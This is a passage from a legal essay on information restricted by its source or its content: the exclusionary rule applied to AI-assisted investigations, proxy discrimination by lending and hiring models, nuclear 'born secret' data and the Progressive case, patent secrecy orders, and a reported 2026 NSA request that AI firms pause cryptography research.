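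Government agencies also buy location data from brokers. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told a US senator that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for data it bought. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 to restrict such purchases, but it did not become law. The wording of *Chatrie* can support either side on whether these purchases require a warrant. Kagan wrote that police intrude on people's privacy when they "demand the information", which does not describe a purchase. But she also wrote that they conduct a search when they acquire or access it, and a buyer does both. The broader wording fits her reasoning better, because buying the data gives police the same power to look back over anyone's movements as demanding it does. Until a court adopts that reading, agencies have little reason to stop buying.

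### The message on the driver's phone

When a search is unlawful, courts often exclude both what police found and evidence derived from it, which lawyers call the fruit of the poisonous tree. In *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States* (1920), federal officers illegally took a company's papers, copied them and had to give them back. Prosecutors then used what the government had learned to demand the originals. The Supreme Court held that the government could not use that knowledge at all. But Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes added that prosecutors could still prove the same facts if they learned them from an independent source. In Chatrie's case, Alito noted, the fruits might include a gun, nearly $100,000 in cash and his confession.

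Suppose an officer stops a driver for speeding, illegally reads the messages on his phone, and finds one that hints at a pharmacy burglary. Detectives, who had no suspect, then run an AI model over number plate readings and pawnshop sales that they lawfully hold, and the model identifies the driver. They check the records it relied on, use them to get a warrant, and find the stolen drugs in his garage.

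The model's inference was clean, because nobody gave it the message. A criminal court would also ask why the detectives ran the model. In *Murray v. United States* (1988), federal agents forced their way into a Boston warehouse and saw bales of marijuana. They left, got a warrant without mentioning the break-in, and came back for the bales. The Supreme Court held that the bales were admissible if the warrant was an independent source, meaning that what the agents saw had neither prompted them to seek the warrant nor affected the judge's decision to issue it.

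The detectives fail that test because the message prompted them to run the model. They would probably pass if they had been running the model every night on all unsolved burglaries, it had identified the driver two days before the traffic stop, and they were already investigating him as a result.

Prosecutors could instead argue that the detectives would have found the drugs anyway. In *Nix v. Williams* (1984), a detective had unlawfully persuaded a murder suspect to lead police to a child's body. About 200 volunteers were already searching the area. The Supreme Court admitted the evidence about the body because prosecutors had shown that the search would have found it. They had to prove this only on the balance of probabilities. This exception, called inevitable discovery, might apply to the drugs if the model was due to run on the pharmacy burglary that Friday and the detectives routinely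 investigated the first name on its list.

Showing that the model *could* have named the driver should not be enough. A capable model can identify many people from lawful records once somebody has a reason to look, so that argument would excuse almost any illegal search. The Court in *Nix* wanted historical facts that a judge could verify. A schedule and a log of earlier runs would count, but a demonstration staged for the trial would deserve the same suspicion as one in a trade secret case.

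Courts also admit evidence whose connection to the illegality is weak enough, an exception called attenuation. They consider how much time passed, whether something else intervened, and how deliberate the misconduct was. In *Utah v. Strieff* (2016), an officer unlawfully stopped a man, learned he had an outstanding arrest warrant for a traffic violation, arrested him and found methamphetamine. The Supreme Court admitted the drugs, partly because the warrant predated the stop and was unrelated to it. Prosecutors would have a weak argument that the model's analysis was an intervening event, because the detectives started it themselves to exploit the message.

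### When prosecutors must prove a clean source

The strictest rule applies to compelled testimony. The Fifth Amendment lets witnesses refuse to incriminate themselves, but the government can make them testify by granting immunity. *Kastigar v. United States* (1972) held that this immunity does not have to bar a later prosecution, as long as prosecutors prove that their evidence came from "a legitimate source wholly independent of the compelled testimony". They may not even use the testimony as a lead or as a reason to focus an investigation on the witness.

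Suppose the driver had mentioned the burglary under a grant of immunity, and the detectives then ran the model. The drugs would be inadmissible even if the records were lawful. The prosecutors would have to account for the decision to run the model, the choice of records and the prompt, without the driver having to show that his testimony had influenced anyone. They would also find it harder to argue that the model would have named him eventually, because the test under *Kastigar* is where the evidence actually came from.

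The prosecution of Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra affair, showed how demanding this can be. North testified to Congress under immunity in 1987, on national television. Prosecutors had sealed the evidence they already had and tried to avoid hearing his testimony, and a jury convicted him in 1989. A federal appeals court set the convictions aside in 1990 because witnesses at his trial might have drawn on his immunized testimony. It required the trial judge to check what each witness had said, line by line if necessary, and the case ended in 1991 without a conviction. An AI model trained on news reports of immunized testimony would create the same difficulty. Prosecutors would be safer using a model that was trained before the testimony and could not search the web.

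### What civil courts could borrow

The test in *Murray* is probably the most useful for civil claims about AI. A court would ask whether the forbidden information prompted the analysis or affected the result. The statistician's friend with his chatbot memo would clearly fail, but a fund whose system had already recommended the sale should pass.

Courts could also do what the U.S. Supreme Court did in *Kyllo*, where it told the trial court to decide whether the warrant would have had enough support without the scan. If a fund gave its system the leaked calendar along with public records, an expert could run the same system again without the calendar. This test works much less well if the forbidden material was in the model's training data, because nobody can easily remove it and rerun the model.

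Justice Thurgood Marshall, who dissented in *Kastigar* because he thought the protection too weak, observed that only the prosecuting authorities can trace how they obtained their evidence. AI developers and the firms that use their models are in a similar position, since they hold the logs and the training data. A civil court could therefore require a firm to prove that its conclusion came from a permitted source, once the claimant has shown that the firm had the forbidden information. That would reverse the burden that *Comet* puts on owners in federal trade secret cases. A strict version of the rule could make a firm liable for a conclusion it reached honestly, because one leaked file had entered a very large data set.

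The comparison has limits, because courts exclude evidence mainly to deter misconduct by the state. In *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921), the Supreme Court let the government keep papers that private individuals had stolen and handed over, since no official had taken part in the theft. Defendants can object only to violations of their own rights, so the driver could not have objected if the officer had read the message on a friend's phone. Trade secret law, by contrast, protects the owner against private thieves, no matter whose computer they broke into.

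Exclusion is also a blunt remedy, since it only keeps evidence from a jury. If a company has already used a secret to design a product, a court must value what the company gained, and it can award damages for only part of that gain if honest research contributed the rest. Under a content rule, an independent source does not help the defendant. Article 9 of the GDPR, for example, would cover the fund's record of the man's diagnosis even if the fund had obtained it from an independent source.

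## Can a decision discriminate on a trait it was never given?

Discrimination law mostly restricts how information is used, so it applies even if an employer only guessed an applicant's religion. It is harder to apply to a model that has no record of anyone's religion but still rejects most members of one faith.

American lawyers distinguish two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait, such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but harms one protected group more than others, without a good enough reason.

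The Supreme Court recognized impact claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power had openly kept Black workers out of the better jobs at a North Carolina power plant. When that became illegal in 1965, the company opened those jobs to anyone with a high school diploma and satisfactory scores on two general tests. These requirements excluded far more Black workers than white ones, and the company had never studied whether they predicted good work. The Court held the requirements unlawful whether or not the company had meant to discriminate.

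In 1991 Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the main federal statute on employment discrimination. An employee must show that a particular practice causes the unequal effect. The employer can then defend the practice as related to the job and necessary for the business. If that defense succeeds, the employee can still win by showing that the employer refused a less harmful alternative that would have worked equally well.

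### A lender that refuses District X

Suppose a lender receives 500 applications from each of two groups, A and B, and 80% of the applicants in group A and 20% of those in group B live in District X. The lender's model is not given applicants' groups. It rejects everyone in District X and accepts everyone else, so it rejects 400 applicants from A and 100 from B.

Deleting group membership from the inputs avoids disparate treatment, narrowly read, because neighbors get the same answer whichever group they belong to. But the model still accepts 20% of group A and 80% of group B, so group A's selection rate is one quarter of group B's. Under a rule of thumb in federal employment guidelines, a rate below four-fifths of the highest group's suggests an unlawful impact.

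The lender could delete the district too, but other variables carry some of the same information. Suppose 70% of group A and 30% of group B use a certain grocery chain, and the same percentages hold for a phone company and a bank branch. A customer of any one has a 70% chance of belonging to A. If the three habits are independent within each group, a customer of all three has a 93% chance. Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, calls such overlaps redundant encodings. He sees no obvious way to decide how strong a correlation must be to cause concern, or when a variable is relevant enough to use despite the correlation.

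### Why models find proxies

A model can learn to discriminate from data that reflects the prejudice of earlier decision makers, as Barocas and Selbst (2016) explain in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*. If a company trains a hiring model on the past choices of managers who undervalued women, the model learns to undervalue women too. Barocas and Selbst add that because programmers rarely intend this, the source of the problem can be unusually hard to find or to explain to a court.

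Accurate data can cause a different problem. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, define proxy discrimination as a disparate impact in which the neutral variable is useful at least partly *because* it affects the protected group. They imagine a life insurer that uses a model to charge more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to tests for BRCA variants, which greatly raise the risk of some cancers. Membership predicts claims because people with a family history of these cancers are more likely to join. If the model already included each applicant's genetic risk, adding membership would probably not improve its predictions, so membership is a proxy for genetic risk. Membership is probably not a proxy for race, even though using it harms Black applicants more, because it would still predict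 claims among people of the same race.

The same test applies to the lender. Suppose 9% of borrowers in District X default, compared with 6% elsewhere. The district's largest employer may be laying people off, so that members of both groups who live there default at 9%. The district then predicts default for a reason unrelated to the groups. Or 10% of group A and 5% of group B may default wherever they live. District X, which is four-fifths A, would still have a default rate of 9%, and the other areas 6%. The district would then be useful only as a proxy for group A, and a member of B who lives there would be refused a loan because of who the neighbors are. The lender sees the same two figures either way and can't tell which explanation is right without knowing who belongs to which group.

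Prince and Schwarcz argue that a model will almost inevitably find proxies when a forbidden trait helps predict the outcome and the other data don't capture the reason more directly. If the obvious proxies are removed, the model uses less obvious ones. More data can therefore sometimes help. If members of A default more often because they have smaller savings, the district may no longer improve the predictions of a model that includes everyone's savings. But this remedy isn't available for a genetic risk that nobody is allowed to measure. The legal scholar Ignacio Cofone also considers blocking variables ineffective, and would instead alter the training data to prevent unequal outcomes.

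### Treatment, impact or neither?

Redlining, in which lenders refused to serve mainly Black neighborhoods, was disparate treatment because the lenders chose the neighborhoods by their residents' race. An unintended proxy is much harder to classify as disparate treatment. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case, the Supreme Court held that a discriminatory purpose means acting at least partly because of an effect on a group, not merely in spite of it. A lender that asked its model only to minimize defaults has no such purpose, and Prince and Schwarcz assume that a model cannot have a discriminatory purpose of its own.

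The difficult case is a lender that discovers District X is useful only because it stands for group A, and keeps using the district anyway. That lender knowingly profits from group membership, which looks a lot like treatment, although a court that followed *Feeney* might still ask whether the lender wanted the effect. A model may also infer the trait internally, like the hospital model described earlier, in which some units tracked whether patients were Hispanic. Such a model arguably uses ethnicity as directly as if someone had typed it in, but a court would probably still ask what the people who deployed it intended.

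If an employer rejects the man with the Tuesday photographs because its software recorded a probable disease, that is disparate treatment. The Americans with Disabilities Act generally protects people whom an employer wrongly regards as disabled, so he could win even if he is healthy. If the software only marked down applicants who travel every fourth Tuesday, he would probably have to rely on the act's separate ban on criteria that screen out disabled people, which would help him much less if he is healthy.

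### Genetic information and where it came from

An unintended proxy for genetic risk may count as neither disparate treatment nor disparate impact. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 forbids employers and health insurers to discriminate on the basis of genetic information. Prince and Schwarcz note that state laws on life, disability and long-term care insurers are inconsistent. The federal statute defines genetic information mainly by its source. It covers genetic tests of a person or their relatives, the relatives' illnesses, and requests for genetic services.

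Suppose an employer's model infers from a woman's purchases and reading that she probably has a high inherited risk of cancer. Nobody has tested her or her relatives. If the model also infers that her mother had breast cancer, that is arguably information about a relative's illness, and the statute might apply. If it produces only a risk score for the woman, the statute probably doesn't apply, even if the score is as accurate as a test. She couldn't sue for disparate impact either, because Congress expressly excluded such claims from the employment part of the act.

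The definition can also cover information that reveals nothing about health. In a 2015 case, a Georgia warehouse company had compared two employees' DNA with DNA from feces that somebody had been leaving in the building, and neither man matched. The company argued that the test showed nothing about the men's risk of disease, but the judge held that it was still a genetic test, and a jury awarded them more than $2 million.

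The act's ban on *acquiring* genetic information is even closer to a source rule. An employer that buys a newspaper and reads about the illness of an employee's father has not violated it, but one that buys a medical database to find out may have. Neither employer may fire the employee because of what it learned. Restricting information by its source made sense when a test or a family history was the only practical way to learn someone's genetic risk. It protects people less as models get better at estimating that risk from other data.

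### Testing for bias without knowing anyone's race

To check whether its model harms one group more than another, a lender needs to know who belongs to each group. US credit rules generally forbid lenders from asking applicants about race, with exceptions that include mortgages and voluntary self-tests. EU rules on sensitive data also make this information harder to obtain. A company that wants to check for racial bias therefore often has to infer race, a kind of inference that privacy law is meant to discourage.

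The standard American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines two sets of census figures. One gives the racial makeup of people with each surname, and the other shows where members of each race live. For two groups, the formula is

P(A | surname, district) = P(A | surname) × P(district | A) / [P(A | surname) × P(district | A) + P(B | surname) × P(district | B)]

Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group A. If she lives in District X, the formula puts her chance of belonging to A at 0.6 × 0.8 / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2), or 86%. If she lives elsewhere, the chance is 27%. The method assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each group. It works poorly for people who took a spouse's name and for names such as Williams, which similar numbers of Black and white Americans have. It also tends to misclassify Black people who live in mostly white areas.

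These errors can distort a test for bias in either direction. An auditor who has no surnames might use addresses to assign everyone to the more likely group, counting all 500 residents of District X as A and everyone else as B. The lender then appears to refuse 100% of A and none of B, when the true figures are 80% and 20%. The auditor could instead count each resident of District X as 80% A and 20% B, and the reverse elsewhere. This gives the true figures here because the lender's decisions depend only on the district.

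But suppose a prejudiced loan officer refuses the 400 members of A in District X and accepts their 100 neighbors from B. The true refusal rates are now 80% and zero. Counting by probabilities gives 64% and 16%, so the estimated gap is 48 percentage points when the real one is 80. The auditor would miss much of the discrimination because the estimate gives everyone in the district the same probability of belonging to A.

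The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes most of the rules on credit discrimination, used this method to investigate car lenders. In 2013 Ally Financial agreed to pay $98 million over claims that its minority borrowers had paid more interest. Car lenders complained that the agency had guessed who the victims were. It had, but the government had no record of the borrowers' race to use instead.

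The data may soon become scarcer. On July 21, 2026, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports in which employers summarize their workforce by race and sex. The commission called the reports unnecessary and potentially unconstitutional, according to Bricker Graydon's *EEOC Votes To Rescind Data Reporting Requirements*. The law firm Seyfarth reports that one commissioner defended the data as a way to detect disparate impact, and that the vote only began the rulemaking process.

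### The federal retreat

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at eliminating disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". It directed all agencies to deprioritize disparate-impact enforcement and review pending cases that relied on the theory, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025). The National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability* notes that the order also directed the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state disparate-impact laws. By August 2026, the Federal Trade Commission had also stopped bringing disparate-impact claims, Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

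An executive order cannot repeal a statute, and Title VII still prohibits unjustified impacts. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion challenging the constitutionality of the EEOC's longstanding reading of those provisions, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). But the law firm Ogletree says employees and state agencies can still sue. It also warns that if the EEOC withdraws its guidelines on hiring tests, as it plans to, employers that validated their tests would lose a safe harbor but remain liable.

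Credit law has changed more. Since 1977 the regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act had referred to an "effects test" for discrimination. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which took effect on July 21, 2026, replaced this with a statement that the act provides for no such test. Neutral criteria now violate the regulation only if they are proxies "designed or applied with the intention" of helping or harming people based on a protected trait. Some lenders asked whether they could keep estimating applicants' race to test themselves for discrimination, but the CFPB declined to answer.

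The CFPB's main argument is that Title VII and the Fair Housing Act contain phrases about the consequences of an action, such as "otherwise make unavailable", and the credit act doesn't. Opponents reply that the congressional reports on the 1976 version of the credit act cited *Griggs* as a guide, and that the Supreme Court has allowed impact claims under a section of the Fair Housing Act that also lacks such a phrase. The CFPB answers that other parts of the Fair Housing Act indicated that Congress expected impact claims.

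The courts will have to decide, and they no longer have to defer to the agency's reading. A federal appeals court accepted impact claims under the credit act in 1982, though with little analysis. On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts group of community developers sued to overturn the change, according to a press release from an organization that represents them (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Theirs is the second such suit (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*).

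For now, the District X lender's position depends partly on the type of loan it offers. Mortgage applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims, which the Supreme Court allowed under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. Car loan applicants must persuade a court that the CFPB has misread the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, or find a state law that helps them.

### Workday's screening software and Colorado's AI law

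The leading American case about AI in hiring depends almost entirely on impact liability. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through the software company Workday's platform and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let his impact claims proceed. She held that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had handed the job of rejecting candidates to its software.

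In 2025 Judge Lin let the age claims proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday said employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period. It denies that the software discriminates and says employers make the hiring decisions. A screening model can disadvantage older people without seeing their dates of birth, since a graduation year shows roughly how old someone is. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software disadvantaged older applicants.

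Colorado tried to regulate such systems directly. Its 2024 AI law required companies that develop or use AI for important decisions, including hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, which included unlawful differences in impact as well as in treatment. Legislators postponed the law until June 2026. An executive order in December 2025 singled it out, saying it might force models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, and the Justice Department joined the case. In May, Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one that takes effect in January 2027. The new law focuses on notice, explanations and human review, and drops the duty to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Colorado's ordinary discrimination laws still apply.

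### The electricity meters in Dupnitsa

European law draws a similar line between direct discrimination, which resembles disparate treatment, and indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact. In *CHEZ* (2015), the CJEU considered a Bulgarian power company that had put its electricity meters on poles, six or seven meters up, in a mainly Roma district of Dupnitsa. Elsewhere it put them at about 1.7 meters, where customers could read them. The company said that people in the district had been tampering with meters. Anelia Nikolova, a shopkeeper in the district who was not Roma, brought the complaint.

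The Court held that she could complain anyway, because the practice disadvantaged her along with her Roma neighbors. The practice would be direct discrimination if the company had adopted or kept it for reasons related to ethnic origin. The Court told the Bulgarian judges to consider the company's remarks that Roma were responsible for most of the tampering. If ethnicity wasn't among the company's reasons, the practice could still be indirect discrimination unless it was an appropriate and necessary way to protect the network. The Court doubted that it was, because the practice treated everyone in the district as a suspect and kept them from checking their own bills.

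On this approach, if the groups are ethnic ones, using the lender's model would probably be indirect discrimination, and the lender would have to justify refusing a whole district. The 100 refused applicants from group B could also complain. For age, disability, religion and sexual orientation, EU-wide protection against discrimination is narrower and mostly covers employment rather than lending.

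### For and against impact liability

Supporters of impact liability argue that intent is hard to prove even when people make the decisions. A model makes this harder, because the people involved may not have intended to discriminate. Many commenters told the CFPB that impact claims were especially important for AI-driven credit models. The agency replied that such claims could burden AI developers and hinder the use of AI to expand access to credit. It said that if unintended effects went unregulated as a result, that was Congress's choice.

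The CFPB's more serious objection is that companies will consider race to avoid disparate-impact liability. The city of New Haven, for example, threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because too few minority candidates had scored well. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment of the candidates who had passed. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that disparate-impact rules put a "racial thumb on the scales". Some commenters replied that lenders, unlike fire departments, don't have a fixed number of places to fill, so helping one applicant need not hurt another. They also complained that the CFPB had given no example of a lender balancing its decisions by race.

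Barocas and Selbst trace this conflict to two theories of what discrimination law is for. The District X model passes if the law is meant to stop people from classifying each other by race or sex, but it may fail if the law is meant to stop practices that keep groups disadvantaged.

The objection is strong against a lender that adds points to group A's scores, but weaker against one that compares two models that both ignore group membership. Suppose a model based on savings also refuses 500 applicants and leads to the same number of defaults, but refuses 300 members of A and 200 of B. The lender loses nothing by switching to it and still judges every applicant by the same standard. An opponent could still say the lender chose that standard because of race, but choosing the first model after seeing both results would be harder to defend.

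Impact liability may also be weaker against accurate models than either side assumes. Barocas and Selbst note that an employer can defend a practice by showing that it predicts job performance, and these models are built to find such predictors. Prince and Schwarcz list traditional impact liability among the ineffective remedies for proxy discrimination. They suggest requiring statistical models that isolate the predictive power of permitted variables, or allowing companies to use only approved factors. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* suggests lawmakers could gradually develop caps on how much a variable may act as a proxy. The paper would leave plaintiffs to find the less discriminatory alternative, as long as they can get the data to test one.

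## Can a fact be restricted no matter who works it out?

Discrimination law mostly restricts how people use a fact, but a few national security laws restrict the fact itself, so even someone who worked it out alone may not be free to repeat it. The broadest of these laws covers nuclear weapons.

### Secrets that nobody in government wrote down

The US government can ordinarily classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 goes further with its category of Restricted Data. According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, the category covers "all data" about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. The only exception is data that the government has removed from the category.

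The definition doesn't depend on who produced the data. Read literally, it covers a physicist's private calculation from the moment she makes it, which is why people call such information "born secret". An older version of the department's rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *10 C.F.R. Subpart B*, applied to people with official access and to "any person who might generate" such information. The physicist breaks the act's main ban on disclosure if she communicates the result with reason to believe that someone will use it to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, but not by calculating alone.

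A rule this broad is hard to obey without knowing the secrets it protects. Cliffipedia's *Born secret* describes early complaints that researchers often could not tell what they were allowed to publish or even discuss. Critics urged the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the program, to publish detailed lists of what was *not* restricted. Such lists help honest researchers, but a long enough list of harmless topics also shows a hostile reader which topics have been left out.

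### The magazine and the hydrogen bomb

In 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer, wrote an article for *The Progressive*, a political magazine, about how a hydrogen bomb works. He said everything in it came from unclassified sources. The editors asked the Department of Energy to check the article's technical accuracy. The department answered that much of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine decided to publish anyway, and the government sued.

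The First Amendment makes American courts very reluctant to block a publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop two newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. According to Judge Robert Warren's opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), the government argued that it could censor even public information that became dangerous once "drawn together, synthesized and collated". The magazine *The Progressive* replied that any diligent person could find the same material.

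Warren found that parts of the article had appeared in scattered public sources, but that nobody had published a correct description of the American design. He distinguished the Pentagon Papers because they were history and no specific statute covered them. He proposed mediation by a panel including weapons scientists and people from the media, but the two sides did not agree to it. On March 26 he issued a preliminary injunction, blocking publication while the case continued. As far as he knew, no American court had ever restrained a publication in this way.

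The judge counted Morland's skill as a reason to stop him. He reasoned that a capable person can learn things from public material that are not obvious to anyone else, and gave the example of the physicist G. I. Taylor, who had calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. Insider trading law, by contrast, rewards this kind of skill.

Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many scientists. But only five countries had the weapon, and he thought the article might help a medium-sized one avoid blind alleys. He based his decision on the fact that a court can later correct a mistake about free speech, while nobody can correct a nuclear war. But this argument works for any sufficiently terrible outcome, however unlikely, and he never estimated how likely the article was to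 cause a nuclear war.

The injunction lasted about six months. MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* recounts how physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn and identified published sources that revealed the secret. The Energy Department classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, then described the secret in a letter to another senator, which a newspaper also printed. The government gave up the case, and the article came out in November. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979) records only that the appeal was dismissed on October 1.

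No higher court ever decided whether the Constitution allows the government to silence someone who infers Restricted Data from public sources. Warren held only that publication would likely break the law. Because he also found that the article's key concepts were not public, he did not have to say whether the act applied to a collection of facts that were all public.

The lawsuit also gave the editors the technical check they had asked for. By suing, the government told readers that an amateur had got important parts of the design right, and by classifying the Argonne letter it showed them which published sources were worth reading. Enforcing the rule in secret would avoid this, but secrecy is hard to reconcile with a fair trial. According to MTSU, when the magazine asked for the injunction to be lifted, the judge replied in a classified opinion that the defendants could not get permission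 to read.

### Secrecy orders on patents

The House Committee on Government Operations examined Restricted Data, invention secrecy and public cryptography in a 1980 report. In all three areas, officials could restrict ideas that came from private people.

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US patent office shows sensitive applications to defense agencies. If an agency concludes that publishing an invention would harm national security, the patent office orders the inventor to keep it secret and withholds the patent. An order lasts a year, but the government can renew it repeatedly. Roughly 6,000 orders were in force in the early 2020s. An inventor can claim compensation for losses caused by an order. An inventor who disobeys one can lose the right to a patent and go to prison for up to two years.

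These orders apply even if the inventor never had access to a government secret, but they don't restrict the fact as completely as the Atomic Energy Act does. Someone else who makes the same invention without knowing about the order is free to publish it, as is a company that never applies for a patent. An AI developer that keeps its models' discoveries to itself would give the patent office nothing to examine.

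### When harmless pieces add up to a secret

Suppose a navy publishes a contract to deepen a harbor berth, the dates of a submarine crew's training course, and a food delivery schedule. None of these is sensitive alone, but together they might show when the submarine will be in port. A 2009 executive order in effect lets agencies classify such an inference, because they can classify a compilation if it reveals a connection that qualifies for classification and that the separate items don't reveal.

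This power covers only the government's own information. A blogger who put the three documents together could publish the result, unless it was Restricted Data. Agencies mostly use this reasoning to refuse requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal records. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), for example, the Supreme Court let the CIA withhold even the names of the universities and other institutions that took part in its research on controlling human behavior, because an observer might use them to work out which researchers had been its sources.

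The legal scholar David Pozen criticized this practice in the *Yale Law Journal* in 2005. He accepted that an adversary can assemble a secret from harmless pieces, but he objected to how agencies had used that logic after the attacks of September 11, 2001. An agency could refuse to release a document without saying who might combine it with what, or what they would learn. A court can't test a claim like that, and an agency could make it about almost any document. Pozen wanted judges to examine such claims much more closely instead of deferring to the agency.

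AI makes the agencies' fear more realistic and Pozen's objection more serious. A system that reads everything can find a use for many more documents, so an agency allowed to withhold anything that could contribute to an inference might withhold nearly everything. But an agency could now test its claim. It could give a model the public records with and without the requested document, and privately show a judge whether the document made the inference possible. The result would hold only for that model and those records, and a better model next year might make the inference without the document, but the test would still give judges more evidence than they usually get.

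### Cryptographers and the NSA in the 1970s

Until the 1970s, government agencies did most of the serious research on codes. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key while an eavesdropper listens. Mathematicians at Britain's signals intelligence agency had found much the same methods a few years earlier. The British government kept their work secret until 1997, but this did not stop Diffie and Hellman from working it out independently.

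In 1977, an employee of the National Security Agency, who said he was writing as a private citizen, warned the main engineering society that publishing cryptography research could violate arms export rules. The next year, the government put a secrecy order on a cipher device designed by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. It withdrew the order within months, after protests from academics.

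The two sides settled on a milder, voluntary system. In 1981 a study group organized by the American Council on Education recommended that researchers send their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency would learn early what outsiders had found and could ask for changes, but authors could ignore its requests and publish anyway. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he opposed even voluntary review.

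### The reported pause of 2026

The dispute returned when AI systems began to do cryptographers' work. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers. They had told the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods.

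Two days earlier, the New York Times had reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). Reuters then reported that Google had paused too, and that the NSA was considering wider rules. These might require security clearances for sensitive work, limit what customers can do with commercial models, and give the agency a first look at significant findings (Geo News, 2026, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*).

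These accounts rest on unnamed sources and don't fully agree. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, wrote that it was unclear whether every company had paused. The companies' joint statement didn't mention a pause. On December 8 the NSA said it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026).

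Reuters could not determine whether the proposed rules would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Congress has passed no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act for mathematics, but a request can be effective without a statute. A professor in 1981 could turn down the NSA with few consequences. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several AI models, so a company with a new model to release has good reason to cooperate. Because nobody has to go to court, no judge examines the government's case as Warren did.

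A binding rule could also affect the people who make the discoveries. One of the Reuters sources said that some non-American cryptographers might be barred from reading their own work once it was classified.

### Is it worth slowing the research?

Shafi Goldwasser supports being careful about disclosure but opposes slowing discovery (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. She argues that people can trust a cryptographic system only after experts have repeatedly tried to break it. She also thinks nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, so American restraint would not prevent adversaries from making them.

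The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the government proposed in 1993 and to which officials would have held the keys. An outside researcher, Matt Blaze, found a serious flaw in it. The NSA's silence about its elliptic-curve seeds caused suspicion for decades, which is another reason to doubt that secrecy makes people trust a standard.

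The best reply is Warren's. When the magazine's supporters said in 1979 that other countries would get the hydrogen bomb eventually, he answered that delay itself can matter a great deal. It matters even more for cryptography, because people can replace a weak code but can't change the physics of a bomb. A secret about a weakness needs to last only until people replace the code, and Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027. Other organizations may take much longer, though, and replacing a code doesn't protect encrypted messages that an adversary has already recorded.

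This is a good argument for withholding the details of a known weakness, which Goldwasser also accepts. It is a much weaker argument for stopping the search. A pause leaves undiscovered weaknesses in place, and it gains little time if competitors are close. According to Geo News, one source put Anthropic's delay at nearly two months, and by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right, the pause had already used up most of the lead.

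Although the disclosure was careful, the public now knows that the weaknesses exist, that they lie in the underlying mathematics, and which standards don't share them. A researcher who knows that a search will succeed is more willing to spend money on it, and so is anyone deciding what to run on a large cluster of AI chips. But the government could hardly have told people to replace their cryptography quickly without giving them a reason.

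### A restricted answer from a chatbot

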